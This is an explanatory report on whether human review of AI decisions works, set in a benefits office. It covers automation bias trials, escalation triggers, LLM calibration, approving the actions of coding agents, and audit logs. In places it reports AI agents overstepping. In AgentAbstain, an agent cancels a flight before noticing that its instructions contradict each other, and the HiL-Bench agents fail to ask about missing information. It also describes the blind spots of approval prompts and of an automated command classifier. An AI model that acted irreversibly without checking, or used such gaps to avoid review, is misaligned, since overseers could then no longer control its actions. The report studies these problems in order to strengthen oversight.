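Written explanations seemed to help the physicians least. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points for those who saw explanations and by 25.8 points for those who saw only the prediction and its confidence, although the difference could be chance. But with explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it had without the AI, with the correlation rising from 0.08 to 0.49. That could be useful if an office wants reviewers to say when they need a second opinion.

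The content of an explanation may matter more than its format. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises earlier research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations improved people's reliance on an AI when they showed where and why it might fail. For example, "Declared income is £500 below recorded income" supports refusing the carer, while "The tax record may not include jobs that ended in the past two months" gives the caseworker a reason to ring her.

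### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If anchoring is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to judge each image before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others to see the suggestion from the start. They recommend that clinicians judge first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, stresses that even physicians deferred more to the AI when its answer came first.

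The detailed results are weaker than that recommendation suggests. The order made little difference to final accuracy, either for the public or for physicians. Among the public, seeing the AI first raised the share of "deferential" participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that received written explanations.

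The definition of "deferential", being right only on cases the AI got right, is also crude. Each member of the public saw just two AI errors, so anyone who found both photographs too difficult counts as deferential, even if the AI never influenced them. This could partly explain why the deferential participants had the lowest accuracy before they saw any advice.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can still give up a good answer for a bad reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then reconsidered them with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output showed them something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The office could ask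 a caseworker who abandons his first view to name the fact that changed his mind.

The EDPS's reason for having caseworkers decide before they see the AI's output is that it makes automation bias easier to detect. This reason is stronger than the evidence on accuracy, because the office can count how often the AI changes a caseworker's mind for better or worse. But the caseworker has to assess every claim in full, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The extra time may be worthwhile for escalated refusals but hard to justify for routine approvals.

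### Warning reviewers about particular cases

A second trial by Qazi's team produced the most encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

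The light used confidence ratings from other models to show the physician which recommendations needed closer checking. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the average. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

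Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from very small to about twice the estimate. The physicians received the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The overall score also doesn't separate catching the AI's errors from wrongly rejecting its correct recommendations.

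A larger doubt is that the researchers planted the errors, and other models may find a planted error easier to spot than a mistake they would make themselves. If all three models had learned the same misconception, the light would be green when the physician most needed a warning. A trial using errors that ChatGPT had made naturally would be a fairer test.

An AI's rating of its own answers can be much less useful. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had three models rate their confidence from one to five on 318 cases. Each model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings barely varied with how difficult dermatologists found the case. Reviewers can't use confidence ratings to choose which files to check if nearly every file gets a 4 out of 5. Other evidence is mixed. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a medical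 study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, but Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that displaying confidence made no detectable difference to synergy.

### Training and time

Qazi's 2025 trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to the AI's mistakes. It is sometimes read as proof that training doesn't work, but everyone in the trial had been trained, so nobody knows how much the mistakes would have lowered untrained physicians' performance. The second trial also admitted only trained physicians, so it leaves the same gap. A useful trial would randomly assign the training and test the EDPS's suggestion of showing reviewers real examples of the system's mistakes.

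These experiments provide even less support for workload limits, because none of them varied how many cases a person had to handle. The case for limits rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose a caseworker has four hours, and needs four minutes to read a file and 15 minutes to ring a claimant. With forty files, reading takes 160 minutes and leaves time for five calls. If the AI is right on 90% of claims, about four of the forty decisions are wrong, and he has to guess which. With twenty files, he can ring ten claimants and has about two errors to find.

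Halving the workload therefore lets him investigate half of the claims instead of an eighth. But if he has come to trust the AI, he may just finish earlier rather than use the extra time to investigate.

### Catching errors at work

Of the remedies researchers have tested, a warning about the particular case has the best evidence of helping people resist wrong advice, though that evidence comes from one trial with planted errors. Expertise also appears to help people catch more mistakes, but an office can't provide it just by installing software. Having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice probably makes them defer to it less, but there is little sign so far that it improves final accuracy. Fluent explanations make people without expertise perform worse when the AI is wrong. The benefits office would be wise to start with warnings on claims that rely on old records, and to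 have its most experienced staff review those claims with enough time to phone people.

Evidence from ordinary work is scarce, and not all of it shows reviewers failing to catch errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment, including blood thinners. That implies clinicians rejected about three quarters of the errors, far more than the radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment.

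*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in which researchers couldn't tell the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot from those of physicians who didn't. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians didn't directly copy the chatbot's assessments, since copying should have made their notes different. But the physicians may have made little use of the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

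None of these studies followed reviewers for months to see whether a remedy kept working after they got used to it. A coloured light might become as easy to ignore as any other warning. Testing this with natural errors would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the office would need about 100 AI errors in each group. If the AI is right on 98% of claims, finding that many errors would mean reinvestigating about 5,000 claims per group. The office would need to reinvestigate more if some caseworkers are much better at catching errors than others.

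## Do the right cases reach a person?

A caseworker can correct an error only if the claim reaches him. In the earlier routing example, the AI gets 840 of 10,000 claims wrong. Suppose the office can review only the 1,000 claims with 60% confidence. These contain 400 of the errors, so the other 440 wrong decisions go out without review. The trigger recall, meaning the share of the AI's errors that fall among the escalated cases, is 400 / 840, or 48%.

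### Errors that no reviewer sees

The share of the AI's errors that the office corrects is the trigger recall multiplied by the catch rate. If caseworkers catch 70% of the errors they receive, the share is 0.48 × 0.70, or about a third. They also overturn some correct decisions. The table compares these caseworkers with others who seldom disagree with the AI.

| | Caseworkers who often object | Caseworkers who seldom object |
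|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 280 (70% of 400) | 120 (30% of 400) |
| Correct decisions overturned | 30 (5% of 600) | 12 (2% of 600) |
| Net errors removed | 250 | 108 |
| Errors left in 10,000 claims | 590 | 732 |

In the first column, 440 of the 590 remaining errors are in claims that no caseworker opened, so better reviewing could remove 150 at most. In the second, 292 of the remaining errors are in claims that a caseworker did open, so extra time or training could remove many more. An office needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss and how many never reach them before it decides whether to spend money on its reviewers or on its trigger.

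All this assumes that the AI's confidence figures are right. Suppose the AI is right on only 93% of the 7,000 claims it rates at 98%. Another 350 errors then go out unreviewed, and trigger recall falls to 400 / 1,190, or 34%. The caseworkers would not notice, because they receive the same 1,000 claims as before. But a random sample of 200 of the 7,000 should contain about 4 errors if the AI is right 98% of the time and about 14 if it is right 93% of the time.

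### Six triggers

Confidence is only one possible trigger, and each alternative has its own blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | AI's confidence is below 65% | Confident mistakes, such as the carer's refusal at 70% |
| Unfamiliar input | Claimant is paid in a foreign currency | Mistakes on claims that look ordinary |
| High stakes | Refusal could lead to eviction | Mistakes on claims that seem less serious |
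| Disagreement between models | A second AI gives a different answer | Mistakes that both models make |
| Request by the affected person | Claimant asks for a caseworker | Mistakes nobody contests, including most wrongful payments |
| Random selection | One claim in every 50 | About 49 in every 50 |

A trigger for unfamiliar input compares a new case with those in the training data. It would not help with the bankrupt payroll company, whose out-of-date records look normal. Mistakes on common problems can be just as serious. The EDPS describes an AI symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied to an NHS general practice service. In 2018 England's care regulator reported that the checker had sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. Heart attacks are not rare, so a trigger for unusual cases might have missed them too.

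A stakes trigger selects cases by how much harm an error would do, not by how likely an error is. If the AI makes errors at its average rate on the 1,000 most serious claims, it will make 84 errors, no more than in a random 1,000. But if each does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the 84 do as much harm as 840 ordinary errors. The office should therefore measure trigger recall by harm as well as by number of errors.

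Disagreement between models works well as a trigger only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a second AI also gets 840 claims wrong, including 500 that the first AI got wrong. The two disagree on 680 claims, which contain 340 of the first AI's errors, so trigger recall is 40%, with fewer reviews than the confidence trigger needs. The models agree on the 500 shared errors, so these go through and may look safer than they are.

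A request from the claimant is the only trigger on the list that is likely to bring new evidence. The carer knows that she lost her job. But she can't ask for a review if she doesn't know there is a mistake, as with the unread questionnaires in Michigan.

Random selection is a poor way to catch errors, but it lets the office estimate how many there are, so the office should use it alongside whichever other triggers it chooses.

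### Does a language model know when it is wrong?

Many newer systems are built on large language models, which can include a confidence estimate in their written answers when prompted. This makes it very easy to build a trigger that sends low-confidence cases to a person. The trigger works only if the estimates predict the model's errors.

A common test is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five scored worse than 0.1875. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access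 (0.105).

The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so they did little to separate its good answers from its bad ones. It was one of the newer models, so an office can't assume that an update will improve calibration. However, the questions were deliberately odd and very different from assessing a housing claim. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book.

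*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. Eight models predicted decisions and outcomes in large sets of records, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated to a person. The researchers used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons.

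A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be right on average but badly wrong on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on judging whether online comments were toxic. A benefits office can therefore learn very little from a provider's overall calibration figure about how well the model is calibrated on benefits claims.

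The models also differed in how much risk they accepted. Even when the prompt stated how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when that accuracy was about 53%. For GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, the figure was about 91%. By Chow's rule, if an error costs four times as much as a review, a well-calibrated system should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. With the same threshold, a model that overstates its confidence by 10 points would escalate only when its real chance of being right is below 65%.

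Telling GPT-5-mini about the fourfold cost and giving it more room to reason raised the share of correct choices between acting and escalating from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a small model to work through the cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. This suggests leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software, which can apply a threshold without error, though a reliable estimate of accuracy is much harder to obtain.

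If an office has a fixed number of caseworkers and always sends them the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence figures, the AI doesn't have to be right on 90% of the claims it marks "90%", as long as lower figures go with more errors. The usual measure of this ranking ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

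In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. For the 87 it went on to attempt, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. That is a useful signal, especially as the model had picked only conjectures it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, but ranking cases by these estimates would still put many in the wrong order.

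A model's internal workings may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, which is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities such models assign to their possible next words separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better. An office that rents a model over the internet often can't see either signal, so it may be worth asking for access in the contract.

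### A threshold with a guarantee

An office that sets its threshold at 90% hopes the AI will be right on at least 90% of the claims it keeps. Some selective methods, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough, come with a statistical guarantee. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built such a method for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer.

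The benefits office could use the same procedure to keep errors below 5% among the claims the AI decides. It would first investigate a random sample of claims to establish the right answers. Starting from a very strict threshold, it would count the AI's errors among the sampled claims above it, then calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It would lower the threshold step by step and stop before that upper limit passed 5%. With invented figures and 90% upper limits, the steps might look like this:

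| Confidence threshold | Sampled claims above it | AI's errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 300 | 9 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 400 | 16 | 4% | 5.6% |

The office would choose a threshold of 95%. At 90%, the observed error rate is 4%, which is below the target, but a sample of this size could easily show 4% when the true rate is above 5%. The method guarantees at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target.

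The extra caution makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues wanted their system to agree with people on at least 90% of the text comparisons it decided, and they repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. A simpler version, which decided a comparison only when GPT-4's own probability for its answer was at least 90%, met the target in 42% of runs. Choosing the threshold from GPT-4's observed error rate alone raised that to 47.5%. The full method, which tries cheaper models before GPT-4, met the target in 90.8% of runs.

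It also left 44% of the comparisons undecided. At the same rate, the benefits office would have to send caseworkers about 4,400 claims a month, enough to occupy twelve of them. A better confidence measure reduces this number. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 how confident it was, the AUROC on one dataset was 0.55, barely better than guessing. They raised it to 0.72 by showing the model examples of different people's past choices and measuring how much its answers agreed.

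The guarantee depends on several conditions, and an office could break most of them without noticing:

- **New cases must resemble the sample.** The payroll bankruptcy or the March update would void the guarantee, and the office would need a fresh sample.
- **The sample's labels must be right.** Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with the majority of human judges. If the office used caseworkers' past decisions as its labels, it would be guaranteeing agreement with them, mistakes included.
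- **Higher confidence should generally mean fewer errors.** Otherwise the procedure may stop early and escalate far more cases than necessary.

Even when all these conditions hold, the 5% is an average, so the AI could still do much worse on carers' claims. The office could run the procedure separately for carers, but only if it investigates enough of their claims. The guarantee also doesn't cover what caseworkers do with the claims they receive.

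### Reviewers who tire

Most routing rules treat a caseworker as equally reliable throughout the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Changes of this size can alter who should decide. Caseworkers are right on 88% of the 2,000 claims the AI rates at 85%, which suggests that they should review them all. But suppose half the claims arrive in the morning, and caseworkers are right on 93% of those and 83% of the afternoon claims. Caseworkers should then review only the morning claims and leave the rest to the AI. This gives 930 + 850 = 1,780 right decisions, compared with 1,760 if caseworkers review every claim, and requires half as many reviews.

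Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that makes this adjustment automatically. It learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session and uses feedback on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the curves of three real people. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Replaying the three people's actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance.

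On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the drift so that differences between the methods would show up. Nobody has yet tested the system with clinicians at work.

In the photograph test, removing the feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. This helps a benefits office, which may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right. It could measure accuracy by time of day and schedule difficult claims accordingly, without a complicated model. It might also give caseworkers a longer break, an option the deferral system doesn't include. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only to route cases.

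### Queues and false alarms

Even when a trigger selects the right claim, a caseworker may not read it in time. Suppose the office also escalates the 2,000 claims with 85% confidence. Trigger recall rises from 48% to 83%, because the 3,000 escalated claims contain 700 of the 840 errors. But the five caseworkers can handle only 1,800 claims a month. If they take them in order of arrival, they will see about 420 errors, just 20 more than with the narrower trigger, after 800 extra reviews. If they start with the claims at 60% confidence, they will see about 520, so the order of the queue matters almost as much as the trigger.

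Long waits begin before staff are fully booked, because claims don't arrive evenly. Consider one caseworker who takes 20 minutes per claim on average. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is

20 minutes × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of his working time that claims take up. If u is 80%, a claim waits 80 minutes. At 95%, it waits more than six working hours. Sharing a queue among several caseworkers shortens the wait, but it still rises steeply as they approach full capacity.

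If refusals go out after 48 hours unless somebody vetoes them, and the carer's claim waits in the queue longer than that, it is refused without anyone checking it, though the records may still list it as escalated. The office should therefore count an error towards trigger recall only if a caseworker opened the claim before the decision took effect.

A wider trigger also produces more false alarms. The AI was right on 600 of the 1,000 claims flagged by the narrow trigger, and on 2,300 of the 3,000 flagged by the wide one. The share of flagged claims that contain an error therefore falls from 40% to about 23%, and caseworkers may start to expect that nothing is wrong. The effect could be much worse for people who supervise AI agents, because hardly any of the requests they receive are dangerous.

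### Approving an agent's actions

An organisation can require approval for each action an agent takes, for certain classes of action, or at set points in its work. People use all three approaches with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

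Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

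Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions (in the loop) to watching the work and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). This is plausible, but these users may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the 9% doesn't measure how often people stop something harmful.

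On Anthropic's service for other companies' software, people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If an agent in the benefits office took irreversible actions at a similar rate, requiring approval only for those would produce about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read properly.

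Approving actions by class works only if the classes are narrow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad.

The same article suggests that people engage more at set checkpoints than when they approve actions one at a time. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors either. It does show that they don't approve plans automatically.

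In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that repeated harmless requests wear down attention. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

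In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Auto mode allows most of the agent's actions, blocks those it classifies as risky, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A person is therefore needed only after the agent has been blocked repeatedly.

These results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic reports that the check caught 89% of dangerous commands, but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked in the same experiment. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims,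 and prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything they could damage.

### Do agents stop when they should?

An agent can also escalate a case itself by stopping to ask a person. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

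In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing essential information from 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could obtain each missing piece by asking a simulated human a relevant question. Recall, which is much like trigger recall, is the share of missing pieces the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

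| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

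The fall in pass rates exaggerates the problem, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to fill every gap to pass. Recall is more informative, and on programming tasks all three models failed to ask about roughly two-thirds of the gaps or more. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for good questions, its questions and its pass rate both improved.

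They also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task descriptions without letting it look at the databases, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once work had begun, so approving a plan at the start is not enough, however carefully people read it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested whether agents can identify when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and one where a single change, such as conflicting evidence or a broken tool, meant it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models were below 50%. A model's skill at the tasks did little to predict whether it stopped when it should, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be more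 cautious.

Some agents recognised the problem too late. One cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Counting how often agents ask for help would miss this failure, because the agent eventually stopped.

For actions that can't be undone, it is safer to put the trigger in the software the agent uses than to rely on the agent to ask. The benefits office could set up its mail system so that no letter to a landlord leaves without a caseworker's approval. Even if the agent misjudged the case, a caseworker would still have to approve the letter before it was sent.

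## Can records and audits show whether human review works?

If a caseworker must approve every letter to a landlord, the office will soon have a long list of approvals, but these show only that someone clicked a button, not that anyone read the letters. To find out whether the reviews work, the office needs fuller records and a way to check them against the facts.

### One claim, field by field

Suppose the carer's claim reaches a caseworker, who rings her and overrides the refusal. A useful decision record might look like this:

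| Field | Entry for the carer's claim | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Declared income £900; tax record £1,400, eight weeks old | What did the AI have to go on? |
| System version | Model 4.2, installed 3 March | Can an auditor rerun the claim? |
| Output and confidence | Refuse, 70% | What did the AI recommend? |
| Trigger and recipient | Income gap over £200; caseworker 17 | Why did a person get the claim, and who was it? |
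| Judgement beforehand | "Probably approve, check second job", 10:02 | Did the AI change his mind? |
| What the reviewer saw | Both incomes with dates; AI's output from 10:04 | Could he have spotted the problem? |
| Time and actions | 19 minutes, including an 11-minute call | Did he look for new evidence? |
| Decision and reason | Override: approve, because the second job has ended | Who changed the result, and why? |
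| Outcome | Added in June: final payslip confirms the job loss | Was the decision right? |

The dates matter as much as the amounts, because without them an auditor can't tell whether the AI misread a correct record or accurately read an old one. If the caseworker's screen showed both incomes but no dates, the office should add the dates to the screen before it retrains the caseworker.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs focus on system events, such as inputs, outputs and errors, and leave out how people exercised oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the AI and a person, when somebody checks the output, and who is responsible for the final decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists more basic defects, including logs that don't identify the operator or the input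 and logs that aren't linked to the system version.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions and proposes a fuller one. The proposed format covers the AI's original output, the override, the reason for it and how long the person took. However, it has no field for what the reviewer saw, and it doesn't require a reviewer's name when a benefits office logs a decision as the AI's and nobody overrides it. The record could therefore be the same whether a caseworker rang the claimant and then agreed with the AI or no caseworker was involved. The office should fill in every field whether or not the caseworker agrees with the AI.

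### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

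Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a benefits system's logs to record the reviewer's name, the reasons for the decision or what was on the reviewer's screen.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs that deployers control. According to the European Commission text, other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 26 covers logs that the AI system generates automatically, so a caseworker's notes in separate software may fall outside it. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think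 it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Six months is too short a time for the benefits office to keep its logs. If an auditor investigated the March refusals in November, the office could already have deleted the logs. It should keep them at least until the deadline for appeals has passed and its own audit is complete.

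An office can also meet the logging duty with records that are useless for judging oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) therefore treats Article 14, on human oversight, as the stronger legal basis for demanding better records, but adds that even a well-structured record is only evidence towards compliance with that article. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies not to rely on an organisational chart and says they need evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers intervention, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

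### Sealing the record

If a claimant sues, someone may be tempted to alter the file in the office's favour. The office has to arrange its own protection against this because Article 12 of the Act doesn't mention tampering, although Solozobov describes the Act's logs as tamper-resistant.

One method uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the record produces a completely different string. In Solozobov's format, each record contains the hash of the previous one. If somebody edits the carer's record in June, its new hash won't match the one stored in the next record. They would have to recompute every later hash to hide the change. An insider who controls the whole log could do that, so the office should send the latest hash every evening to an outsider, such as the council's external auditor.

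When the payslip arrives in June, the office records the outcome in a new entry linked to the original, because editing the original would break the chain.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid digital signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or correct. For example, a caseworker could type "rang claimant" without ringing her. The office could check some entries against other records, such as its phone bill. It could also compare the number of decision records with the number of letters sent, which would reveal claims that never entered the log.

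### Claimants' privacy and monitoring of staff

A record detailed enough for an audit contains a lot of personal information about the carer. Solozobov suggests storing hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. An auditor who already has the tax record could then confirm that the AI received £1,400, but she couldn't rerun the claim from the hash. Hashing also doesn't protect incomes well, because someone could hash every plausible monthly figure and look for a match.

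Encryption would suit the office better. It could store the encrypted data in the chain and keep the key elsewhere, where only auditors and appeals officers could use it. When the office no longer needed the data, it could destroy the key, which would make the income figures unreadable but leave the chain intact.

Caseworkers have privacy interests too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that needed only about 32 person-hours to set up logging for its AI workflows. The logs identified the customer organisation using the system, but not the individual overseeing it. Identifying individuals would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

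The benefits office can't avoid this problem entirely, since it needs to know whether any caseworker approves everything. But if managers use the time field to rank staff, caseworkers will learn to leave files open longer, and the field will stop being useful. A reasonable compromise is for the quality team to see individual records under pseudonyms while managers see only team totals. The quality team would identify a caseworker only if it had grounds to investigate, and the office would tell staff this in advance.

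### Why an override rate proves so little

The override rate is the easiest measure of review, because the office can read it straight from the log. These two invented offices have the same rate:

| | Good AI, careful reviewers | Weaker AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI's errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 15 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 2 | 5 |
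| **Override rate** | 2% | 2% |
| **Accuracy of overrides** | 90% | 75% |
| **Catch rate** | 90% | 15% |
| Errors left | 4 | 90 |

A high override rate is no better evidence than a low one that human review works. The bail judges often overrode the algorithm's advice to detain, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the cause could be a change in the AI, the claims or the reviewers.

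The accuracy of overrides is more informative and takes fairly little work to measure, because each office has to investigate only 20 claims. But it leaves out the errors that reviewers accepted. In the second office, three out of four overrides are right, but 85 of the AI's 100 errors got through. To measure the catch rate, the office has to find errors among the 980 claims where the reviewer agreed with the AI, or plant errors itself.

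### Planted errors

Airport security tests its screeners by adding images of fictional threats to luggage X-rays. If the benefits office tests its reviewers in a similar way, by adding old claims that the AI got wrong to the queue, it should change the names and make sure the software sends no letters or payments for those claims.

Some planted claims should be ones the AI decided correctly. Otherwise, a caseworker who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The test also shouldn't include too many errors, because caseworkers who expect a mistake in every third file will read more carefully than usual. The AI's real mistakes are better than invented ones, although the test will still miss any kind of error the office has never discovered.

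If caseworkers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. That is precise enough to judge the review process as a whole. A single caseworker who catches four out of ten could have a true rate from 12% to 74%, so the office shouldn't discipline him on that evidence. Reviewing 100 planted errors at 20 minutes each also takes 33 hours, not counting the correct claims mixed in with them.

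### An audit of 300 claims

Planted errors test the reviewers, but they can't be used to check claims that no reviewer receives. In the routing example, these include the 7,000 claims a month that the AI rates at 98% confidence. If that rating is accurate, about 140 of them will be wrong, which the office accepts. If the AI is right on only 93%, about 490 will be wrong.

To find out, the quality team first checks that the log is complete, because a random sample of an incomplete list may miss the worst cases. It then chooses 300 of these claims at random, and caseworkers decide them again without seeing the AI's output, a procedure known as blind re-decision.

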